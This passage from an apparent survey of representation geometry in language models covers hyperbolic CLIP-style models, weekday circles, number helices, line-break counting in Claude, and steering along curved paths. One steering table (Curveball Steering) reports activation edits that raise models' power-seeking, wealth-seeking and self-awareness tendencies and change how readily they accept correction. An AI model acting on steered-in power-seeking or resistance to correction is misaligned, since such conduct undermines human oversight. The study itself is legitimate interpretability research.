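The angle between a cone's axis and its edge is arcsin(0.2/u), and it stays at its maximum of 90 degrees when u is 0.2 or less. At u = 0.4, the angle is 30 degrees. In every released model, about 98% or more of the caption cones were at or very near the maximum, where a cone covers half the space around its caption. Images can easily lie inside such a cone even if the model hasn't learned which concepts are more general.

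True caption-image pairs satisfied the cone test much more often than mismatched pairs in most comparisons. However, this could be only because matching captions and images point in similar directions, as they do in flat CLIP.

The formula also gives the model a shortcut for removing violations, because lowering the curvature reduces u, which widens every cone. In six training runs, the cone loss pushed the curvature down at every measured step until c reached 0.1.

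Without the cone loss, c still fell to 0.1, but took about 10,000 steps instead of 7,400, so the cone loss was not the only cause. In those runs u briefly rose to about 1.6 or 1.7, so the models passed through a clearly curved regime but did not stay there. In the two runs that Kim and colleagues extended to 40,000 steps, u fell to about 0.1. They could not determine why the vectors shrank, because weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks a network's weights, may have contributed.

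### Hierarchy in the lengths of vectors

A model could still place general concepts closer to the origin in a nearly flat space. Kim and colleagues tested this by pairing 100 object classes with their broader categories. They counted how often the specific concept was further from the origin than the general one, then repeated the count after shuffling the pairs. For the middle-sized MERU, the specific concept was further out in 61% of both true and shuffled pairs. The largest gap in any released model was about 5 percentage points, with the specific concept further out less often in true pairs than in shuffled ones.

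This test can miss moderate effects. In simulations, it detected a planted effect in 80% of trials only when the effect reached about 13.5 points. It also can't detect a pattern in which specific concepts as a group are further out than general ones, because shuffling preserves that pattern.

Other tests found small effects. Within branches of the hierarchy, MERU placed specific classes slightly further from the origin than their categories, even after correcting for text length, but HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP did not. All three model families tended to place the caption of a whole image further out than the caption of one of its parts, and did so more often than with shuffled pairs. But once the angle between two captions was known, their distances from the origin added almost nothing to predictions of whether they belonged together.

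Angles also account for the hyperbolic model MERU's closer match with WordNet, and flat space can represent angles equally well. Distances between WordNet classes had a correlation of 0.49 with angles in MERU and 0.37 with angles in CLIP. Adding differences in vector length to the angles explained only 0.13 percentage points more of the variation, although the test could usually detect an increase of 0.9 points.

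HyCoCLIP retrieved images of broad categories with an average precision of 0.33, compared with 0.19 for CLIP and 0.18 for MERU. MERU is also hyperbolic, so HyCoCLIP's advantage probably comes from something other than geometry. Its training on parts of images is a plausible cause, but Kim and colleagues did not test this separately.

Finally, they moved along paths from specific concepts towards the origin and checked whether the nearest concept became steadily more general. When the only candidates were a concept's true ancestors, the four models in the main test recovered part of the order. When every concept in the hierarchy was a candidate, a few wrong concepts were nearest for 87 to 99% of the paths at the worst step.

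The audit shows that a model can train in hyperbolic space, perform well and still behave almost exactly like a flat one. Kim and colleagues do not conclude from this that the models lack hierarchy or that hyperbolic geometry is unsuitable for them. The three families share the same cone formula and similar training methods, so a different design might keep its vectors in the curved regime.

### Applying the test to HELM

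The result for image-text models may not apply to language models. HELM has an overall curvature of −1, and a normalisation step before each block sets the length of s. At the start of training, this length is the square root of the number of coordinates, or about 19.6 for the 120-million-parameter model. At u = 19.6, H is 5.3, so HELM starts well inside the curved regime.

But before training, the same step gives every token's vector the same length, so distance from the origin cannot encode generality at that point in the network, and the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them. Training can change the lengths because the normalisation includes learned scaling factors. He and colleagues do not report the vector lengths in the trained model, so we cannot tell whether HELM stays in the curved regime or whether its general concepts lie closer to the origin.

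## Circles, curves and the choice of distance

The best-supported curved structures in ordinary language models mostly come from concepts whose values have an order, such as weekdays, numbers and positions in a line of text, rather than from hierarchies. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". Its main examples from language models are loops and curves, which bend in the surrounding space but have no intrinsic curvature.

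### Weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues searched for concepts that need more than one dimension. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. They grouped similar directions in GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and ranked these by irreducibility. The cluster for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th.

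They then asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so having a circle does not mean a model can calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral and Llama use the circle. They fitted a linear probe that maps the hidden state of day number α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), then replaced this point with another day's and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state with the other day's. When they moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

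Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's point towards Sunday, while "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggests that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that reading. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times shifted the points by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day's hidden state halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step outside the weekday plane changed it by 1.8 hours when the step was towards "early" and by 1.1 hours when it was towards "late".

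The space between days does not represent uncertainty either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the points moved from one of the two days towards the centre of the circle instead of around it. In web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the points formed seven separate clusters.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states that happen to form a circle. This is closer to the linear representation hypothesis than a continuous ring would be, because each day has its own direction from the centre. However, neighbouring directions overlap heavily, with a cosine of 0.62 if the days are evenly spaced. They also cite Feucht and others (2026), who report that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition. This need not contradict the intervention results,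 since a model could read the day from the circle and then do the addition in another form.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have many more values than weekdays. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums a + b of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these correctly. At each layer, the researchers modelled the hidden state of a as

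h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a matrix that they fitted by regression. The first term moves along a straight line as a grows, and each cosine–sine pair goes around a circle once every T numbers. A line and one circle together give an ordinary helix. The numbers 7 and 17 have the same position on the circle with period 10, which tracks the last digit, but different positions along the line.

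To test the formula, they gave the model a different sum, a′ + b, and replaced the hidden state of a′ with the fitted one for a. They then measured how much the score of the answer to a + b rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J for several tasks. For comparison, it also gives the rise when the replacement was the actual hidden state of a, its nine main axes of variation, or a polynomial with as many terms as the helix.

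| Task | Actual hidden state | Helix | Nine main axes | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix did better than the nine main axes on the first three tasks and worse on the last three, so the hidden states of numbers probably have further structure that the helix misses. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect on addition, so the original helix's success there isn't due to the flexibility of its formula.

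Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding angles, as on a clock. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. Their sum is 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees, the angle for 2, the last digit of 12. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into the answer.

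### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed account of how a model uses a curve is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it must compute how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

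In a test on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, a linear probe after the first layer explained 98.5% of the variation in the number of characters since the last line break. The average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along one direction.

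Removing these six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count, within the same dimensions, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

One reason Gurnee and colleagues give for the curve is that it can separate neighbouring counts in six dimensions while keeping all the vectors at similar lengths. Keeping 150 counts distinguishable along a single direction would require some vectors to be far longer than others, and the normalisation steps in a transformer remove most differences in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Packing the counts into six dimensions makes the curve ripple, so the cosine similarity between two counts becomes negative and then positive again as they get further apart.

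The second reason is computational: a linear map can rotate a curve, but on a single line it can only stretch or flip. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads therefore respond most strongly when the line of text is nearly full. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters remaining. Near the end of the network, this estimate and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

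*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B. As the character count increases, the curve rotates in the plane of two of its three main axes and rises almost steadily along the third.

### How periodic word statistics produce circles

Karkada and colleagues derive circles from the same matrix M of normalised co-occurrences that explained the order of splits in a taxonomy. They assume that the co-occurrence of two months, or two weekdays, depends only on the time between them. For weekdays, the entry of M for two days k apart, counted the shorter way around the week, is then a value f(k), so each row of M is the previous row shifted by one place.

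Now multiply M by the list cos(2πnj/7), where j runs over the seven days and n is a whole number. The result is the same list multiplied by

λₙ = f(0) + 2[f(1) cos(2πn/7) + f(2) cos(4πn/7) + f(3) cos(6πn/7)].

The list is therefore an eigenvector. The corresponding sine list has the same eigenvalue because it is the same wave with a different starting point. The eigenvectors give the words' coordinates, so the cosine and sine lists with n = 1 place the days around a circle.

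Suppose f falls from 1 to ½, ¼ and ⅛ as the gap grows from zero to three days. The largest eigenvalue, 2.75, belongs to a constant list, which doesn't distinguish the days. The eigenvalues for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 1.29, 0.48 and 0.36, so the circle with n = 1 accounts for 61% of the variation among the days. The other two pairs go around two and three times a week, which makes the curve ripple outside the circle's plane. Karkada and colleagues attribute the ripples in language models to such higher frequencies. Years don't repeat, so the same theory predicts an open curve for them.

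Storan and colleagues mention a saddle-shaped variant of the circle, nicknamed the "Pringle", which adds a third coordinate, cos 2θ, to the circle's cos θ and sin θ. A saddle has negative intrinsic curvature, but this does not support hyperbolic geometry here because the months lie only along the rim, a closed curve with no intrinsic curvature. They also explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had found in language models. A sphere has positive intrinsic curvature, the opposite of hyperbolic space.

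### Evidence against single directions, but not for hyperbolic space

The weekday circle, the number helix and the character-count curve are evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis only if "linear" means one direction per concept. A single direction is enough to read the character count, but Claude uses at least six dimensions to compute with it. All three curves lie in or close to low-dimensional flat subspaces, with at most nine dimensions for the helix.

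Linear probes can read all these curves, and the extra dimensions let them read more. No multiple of a number a can separate even numbers from odd ones, but the helix includes cos(πa), which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Lee and colleagues list a more difficult case for linear methods, from a GRU in which the positions of tokens form concentric layers like those of an onion.

None of this supports hyperbolic geometry. A circle has no intrinsic curvature, and if we measure distance around it, it is as unlike a tree as possible by Gromov's four-point test.

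In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared possible shapes directly. For each shape, they specified how far apart the concepts should be and fitted a linear map from the hidden states to three dimensions that reproduced those distances as closely as possible. They then measured the error on new examples. In all three of their main models, a circle fitted calendar dates best when the question was about the order of events. When the question was about seasons, separate clusters fitted best. The best-fitting shape therefore depends on the task as well as the concept. The seven candidates included lines, semicircles and clusters but no trees, and adding tree distances would allow the same comparison for a taxonomy.

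### Four ways to measure distance

Whether a set of hidden states looks curved depends on how one measures distance. The table compares three measures for the seven days of the week, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1.

| Days apart | Straight line | Along the circle | 1 − cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 1.90 |

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, days three apart are three times as far apart as neighbouring days along the circle, 2.2 times as far in a straight line, and five times as far by cosine distance (one minus the cosine). Cosine distance is not a true distance, because two one-day steps add up to 0.75, less than the 1.22 for a single two-day step.

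The space of hidden states is flat if we measure distance along straight lines. If we use the angle between vectors instead, only their directions matter, and all directions together form a sphere. For example, the endpoints of three perpendicular vectors of equal length form a triangle with 60-degree angles when straight lines connect them. If we connect the same endpoints by the shortest paths on the sphere, the triangle has three right angles, which is a sign of positive curvature.

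Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain how cosine similarity can still carry information about distances along a curve. Suppose that two values of a concept are a distance d apart, such as the number of days between two dates. Suppose also that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their vectors is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that falls as d grows. For identical values, g(0) = 1. If the vectors have length 1, the squared straight-line distance between them is

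2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²,

where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Each small step in the concept therefore produces a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long in the representation. Adding up small steps shows that the whole path is longer by the same factor. Cosine similarity only has to match the concept's distances locally, and the shortest path along the curve then recovers them globally.

Modell and colleagues tested this by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest paths through the links. For calendar dates in an OpenAI embedding model, path length correlated at 0.97 with the time between dates. For colours, the match with the colour wheel was weaker. For years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, the order along the curve was almost perfect, but the distances did not match the differences between years. When the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year),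 where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation was 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the first scale failed, so it needs testing on other models. The method is also fragile, because one false link between distant parts of a curve can shorten many paths. For the embedding model, the distances matched only after they reduced the vectors to a few dimensions, although the discarded dimensions also contained structure.

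A fourth option is to measure how much a change in the hidden state affects the model's output. For small changes, the standard measure is Fisher information. At the last layer, the squared length of a small step v is

vᵀFv, where F = Σ pᵢ(uᵢ − m)(uᵢ − m)ᵀ.

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, uᵢ is its unembedding vector, and m is the probability-weighted average of these vectors. A step that leaves all the probabilities unchanged has length zero. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues, which they estimate by whitening, uses the same formula but weights every token equally, so it is the same everywhere and makes the space flat. F changes with the hidden state, so it can make the space curved.

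This curvature need not come from hierarchy. If a model has only three possible tokens to output and can give them any probabilities, the possible distributions form part of a sphere under the Fisher distance, so their curvature is positive. Under the same distance, normal distributions of every mean and spread form a space of constant negative curvature.

Gupta and colleagues applied Hellinger distance, which is proportional to Fisher distance for small changes, to the weekday circle. When they moved the hidden state around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. By this measure, the evenly spaced circle is more like seven tight groups with large gaps between them. The same edits at layer 28, near the output, produced smoother changes. Part of the pattern comes from the scores of the weekday tokens, but a weaker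 version remained when the researchers excluded those tokens.

### Which changes of coordinates leave a claim true

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates leave it true. These changes must form a group, meaning that one can combine and undo them. Yao and colleagues also want a claim to specify the object it concerns, such as a direction or a plane, and the procedure for finding that object. On this view, the "linear representation hypothesis" is a family of different claims.

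The affine group contains the similarity group, which contains the isometry group. The affine group allows any invertible linear map plus a shift. The similarity group allows only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, and the isometry group also rules out scaling. The next table applies these groups to an idealised weekday circle.

| Claim | Largest group that leaves it true |
|---|---|
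| The seven days lie in a plane | Affine |
| A linear probe with a constant term can read the days' positions in the plane | Affine |
| The days form a loop in calendar order | Affine |
| The loop is a circle, not an ellipse | Similarity |
| Three days are 2.2 times as far apart as one | Similarity |
| The circle has radius 1 | Isometry |

The evidence for a claim can hold under a smaller group of transformations than the claim itself. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, and stretching one coordinate can change the ranking. The statement that six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in Claude's character counts therefore holds only under the similarity group, while the linear probe's accuracy holds under the affine group.

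Claims about curvature are sensitive in the same way. Suppose a model stores the weekday and the month of a date as angles u and v on two separate circles, giving the point (cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v). These points form a surface with no intrinsic curvature, because each circle is a rolled-up line. Adding half of the third coordinate to the first is an invertible linear map, so the surrounding space stays flat. But the surface now has an intrinsic curvature of +½ where u and v are both zero, and −½ where u is 180 degrees and v is zero. The negative curvature comes entirely from the change of coordinates, so we can't infer anything about weekdays or months from it.

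The choice of group is not entirely free, because a claim about the function a model computes must hold for every set of weights that computes it. Park and colleagues showed that any invertible linear map at the last layer preserves the predictions if the unembedding vectors change to compensate. Attention heads have a similar freedom because they compare queries with keys by dot product. Stretching a coordinate of every query and shrinking the same coordinate of every key by the same factor doesn't change the result. Many current models encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates, which limits this freedom, but Yao and colleagues show that enough remains to change lengths and cosines.

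In the line-break study, Gurnee and colleagues reported cosine similarities close to 1 between character counts and line widths inside an attention head. In a standard head, different weights could produce the same behaviour with different cosines. The dot products would stay the same, and so would the head's attention to the previous line break, which the researchers also measured.

One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that researchers must then show that the geometry is stable across training runs before generalising from it.

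To avoid the problem, they also suggest measuring the distance between two key vectors by the average squared change in attention scores when one replaces the other. Like Fisher distance, this measures the effect of a change rather than its size in particular coordinates, so it stays the same when the coordinates change. However, it depends on which inputs are used for the average, just as Gupta and colleagues' results depended on the layer they edited. No one has yet used either distance to test whether a taxonomy in a language model is hyperbolic.

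## Steering along curves instead of straight lines

Ordinary steering adds a fixed vector to a hidden state, which moves it along a straight line. If the values of a concept lie along a curve, this line leaves the curve. Suppose two values lie on a circle of radius 1, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.25, 0.43), which is only 0.5 from the centre. The midpoint of the shorter arc between them is (0.5, 0.87), which is 1 from the centre. Both midpoints have the same angle, but the model may never produce a hidden state like the one on the straight line while processing ordinary text.

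On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between two points separated by an angle θ lies cos(θ/2) from the centre. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle, this distance is 0.90 for neighbouring days and 0.22 for days three apart. The midpoint between two opposite points is the centre, where the angle is undefined.

A fixed vector can also fail when it is reused from another starting point. The vector Tuesday minus Monday takes Monday exactly to Tuesday. Adding it to Thursday gives a point 1.76 from the centre, at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday, so it turns Thursday back towards Wednesday instead of forward to Friday.

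In 2026 several groups proposed steering along the curve instead of in a straight line. Their methods beat straight steering in many of the reported tests, but most of the comparisons also changed something besides the shape of the path.

### Following a fitted curve

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the hidden states for the different means lay along a curve.

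They then tried to move last-layer hidden states from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The straight method added half the difference between the average hidden states for 700 and 300. The model's predictions reached a mean of 500, but their spread became much too large. The curved method moved the hidden states along a spline, a smooth curve fitted through the averages for the intermediate means, which kept the spread much closer to 100. The spline needs labelled examples at intermediate values, while the straight method needs them only at the two ends.

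The bend in the hidden states may not be what broadens the predictions. At the last layer, the log-probabilities depend linearly on the hidden state, apart from a step that normalises its length. The midpoint of two hidden states therefore averages their log-probabilities. For exact normal distributions with means 300 and 700, the average is

−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (4 · 100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2 · 100²) + constant,

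which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, exactly the target. The normalisation could only make it narrower. The extra spread thus suggests that the model's distributions have heavier tails than a normal distribution. These tails matter little at either end of the path but a great deal halfway.

Broad predictions also occur without steering. When the numbers in a prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adapted quickly, but the spread of its predictions rose and took about 300 tokens to recover. A state with a large spread is therefore not necessarily one that the model reaches only when steered.

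Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted splines to weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", reduced the hidden states at layer 28 to 64 dimensions, and averaged them for each correct answer. For every pair of answers, they replaced the hidden state with 50 successive points along the spline or along the straight line. Probability moved through the days in order along the spline, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

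They also measured how well distances between hidden states correlate with distances along the matching curve of output probabilities. Distances along the spline correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances correlated at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. Part of the spline's advantage is automatic, because both curves get longer with each value they pass through. The method also requires the researcher to know the order of the values and whether they form a loop.

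The circle is probably not the right path for steering between weekdays. Earlier work had found that models are least sensitive to changes near the hidden states they normally produce. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28, at many points on and around the circle. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the circle like spokes. Leaving the circle along a spoke may therefore matter less than stopping on the circle between two days. Engels and colleagues also found that Mistral's answers depend mainly on a point's angle, which suggests that its distance from the centre matters less.

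The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The seven weekday tokens share 74% of the probability at the position where Wurgaft and colleagues read the answer, but 2% in the sentences that Gupta and colleagues used, such as "On Monday, she missed her train".

### Learning the path from data

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) used polynomial kernel PCA, which does not require knowing the shape of the curve. The method adds products of coordinates to the original coordinates and then finds the main axes of variation. This can straighten a curve. On a circle, for example, x² and y² always add up to the same number, so plotting y² against x² gives a straight line.

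The method steers in three steps:

1. Map examples with and without a behaviour into the new space and calculate the average of each group.
2. For each generated token, map its hidden state into the same space and move it a distance α in the direction from one average to the other.
3. Map the result back approximately, and restore whatever part of the original hidden state the mapping had lost.

A straight step in the new space becomes a curved one in the space of hidden states, and its direction and length vary from token to token. Raval and colleagues compared this kind of steering with adding a difference of means, in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows of the table give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing an answer that shows the behaviour. The last four give the increase in the score out of 100 that another language model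 gave the text's tone.

| Behaviour or tone | Llama: curved | Llama: straight | Phi: curved | Phi: straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
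| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved method had the larger effect in 10 of the 16 comparisons and the straight method in five, most of them on tone. The straight method hardly changed Phi's choices, so the large gaps for Phi may partly reflect a weak baseline. The two methods also measure α in different spaces, so the same α does not produce edits of the same size.

Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature. In tests with artificial data on spheres, the two methods performed similarly when curvature was low, but straight steering did much worse when curvature was high. Their evidence that real hidden states are curved is weaker. They divide the length of the shortest path between two points by a straight-line distance, and treat a ratio above 1 as distortion. But they measure the path in the units of the hidden states and the straight line in the compressed space of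 an autoencoder, so a decoder that stretched all distances threefold would give a ratio of 3 without any curvature.

The method also requires more resources than straight-line steering. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per dataset, and mapping activations into another space and back may slow the generation of every token.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, learned the path from the model's outputs. They trained a small network, the encoder, so that distances between its outputs match the differences between the model's next-token probabilities. If J is the encoder's table of derivatives at a hidden state, the squared length of a small step v is

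‖Jv‖² + ε‖v‖²,

where ε is a small constant. A step is long if it changes the model's predictions and short if it does not, much as with Fisher information. The steering path is the shortest one by this measure, and a numerical solver finds it by adjusting the points between two fixed ends. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, but no labels for the individual prompts and no information about their order.

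Oozeer and colleagues repeated the four tasks of Wurgaft and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how far the model's outputs along each path were from its ordinary outputs, so lower values are better.

| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 64 dimensions | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Spline, 64 dimensions | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
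| Learned path, 4,096 dimensions | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

The learned path was much better for weekdays and months, and worse for letters and ages. The spline was hardly different from the straight line, which counts against the idea that following the curve is what helps. The spline and the straight line may have done poorly because they changed only 64 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions and left the rest as the original prompt had set them, while the learned path replaced all of them.

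This difference can explain part of the result without any curvature. The learned path made the target day the most likely answer at its end for 76% of weekday pairs, compared with 29% for the other two. But a straight line between the same two ends that also replaced all 4,096 dimensions would finish at the same hidden state, so it would give the same answer there. When Oozeer and colleagues trained encoders on 64 dimensions, none of the 22 versions they tested steered better than the straight line. They list a straight line in 4,096 dimensions as a control for future work. Each path took about 30 seconds to compute, or about three minutes using exact derivatives of the model instead of the encoder.

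In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) steered models between personas, such as a conflict-averse paediatrician or a character from a novel. They gave about 2,000 persona descriptions to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, asked each persona 40 questions, and averaged the resulting hidden states. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours, treating a step in an unusual direction as longer than one in a common direction. The steering path follows the shortest chain of links between two personas, smoothed by a spline.

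They tested the method on pairs for which this path deviates most from a straight line. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Coherence measures how similar the model's replies are across a dialogue, and smoothness measures how consistently its personality scores move towards the target.

| Path | Coherence | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Rotation that preserves length | 0.60 | 0.55 |
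| Chain of neighbours, no spline | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Smoothed path | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Human raters also rated the smoothed path's dialogues as more natural, at an average of 3.82 out of 5 compared with 3.41 for the straight line. For pairs whose path was almost straight, all the methods performed about equally well. Preparing the personas and their links took about an hour per model, and looking up a path takes less than a millisecond.

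Most of the gain in coherence came from stepping through personas that the researchers had already observed, since the unsmoothed chain produced 0.09 of the 0.14 improvement. Smoothing mattered more for the gradual change in personality scores. Coherence is an imperfect measure of quality, because a model that repeats itself would score highly.

### Hyperbolic steps at uncertain tokens

*Hesitation Has a Geometry* describes Hyperbolic Entropy Steering (HEST), which aims to improve mathematical reasoning by editing only the tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain. HEST measures uncertainty as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p. For the main test model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, it edits tokens where the entropy is above 1, the level for about 2.7 equally likely tokens. It edits about 1% of the tokens in a typical solution.

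The direction of the edit comes from a probe, a small neural network that maps each hidden state to a point in a 128-dimensional Poincaré ball. The researchers trained the probe on the model's own solutions to 100 problems, with entropy as the only label. Training moves confident states closer to a learned point ξ on the boundary of the ball than uncertain states.

Every point in the ball is infinitely far from the boundary, so "closer" needs a definition. The Busemann function supplies one by comparing distances to a point p that moves towards ξ. It takes the distance from y to p, subtracts the distance from the centre to p, and finds the limit as p approaches ξ. For curvature −1, this limit is

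b(y) = log( ‖ξ − y‖² / (1 − ‖y‖²) ).

The function b is zero at the centre and negative for points closer to ξ than the centre is. If ξ is (1, 0), the point (0.5, 0) has b = log(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. Its hyperbolic distance from the centre is 1.10, so it is closer to ξ by exactly that amount. The point (0, 0.5) has b = log(1.25/0.75) = 0.51 and is further from ξ than the centre is.

HEST moves each uncertain state's point a fixed hyperbolic distance t along the geodesic towards ξ, which lowers b by exactly t wherever the point starts. To see why, one can draw hyperbolic space as the region above a flat floor, with ξ infinitely far up. The geodesics towards ξ are then vertical lines, and a small upward step dx at height x has hyperbolic length dx/x. Moving up a hyperbolic distance t therefore multiplies the height by eᵗ. Since b equals a constant minus the logarithm of the height, it falls by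 t.

For curvature −c, a step of size t produces a drop of √c · t. The probe learned c = 0.74 and the step size was 0.5, so the predicted drop was 0.43. The measured drops matched the prediction to three decimal places.

This result guarantees that a step of fixed length changes the readout by the same amount everywhere, but its effect on the model's uncertainty can vary. On unseen problems, the readout's rank correlation with entropy was only 0.55. A flat probe's readout, −ξ · z, also falls by a constant amount with every step of fixed length. But in the ball the geodesics converge on ξ, so the direction of a step depends on the starting point, while in flat space all steps are parallel.

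Finally, an iterative calculation finds a change to the hidden state that moves the probe's output to the new point, and the model chooses the token again. The typical edit is about 6% of the hidden state's length. Each edited token requires one extra pass through the model, plus the probe's calculations. In one geometry problem, the first edit made the model place the right angle at the correct corner of a triangle. The model then swapped the names of two sides but still reached the right answer. In most of the other problems that HEST corrected, the first token to change was only a choice of wording.

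The researchers tested three models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school problems. Accuracy rose in five of the six model and dataset combinations, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. The next table compares HEST with variants on the main model. Each entry is the change in accuracy from ordinary decoding, in percentage points.

| Edit | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
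| Hyperbolic probe, uncertain tokens | +1.80 | +0.53 |
| Flat probe, uncertain tokens | −0.80 | −0.15 |
| One fixed vector, uncertain tokens | +1.80 | +0.08 |
| Hyperbolic probe, reversed direction | +0.40 | +0.15 |
| Hyperbolic probe, every token | −0.20 | – |
| One fixed vector, larger, every token | −4.20 | −0.61 |

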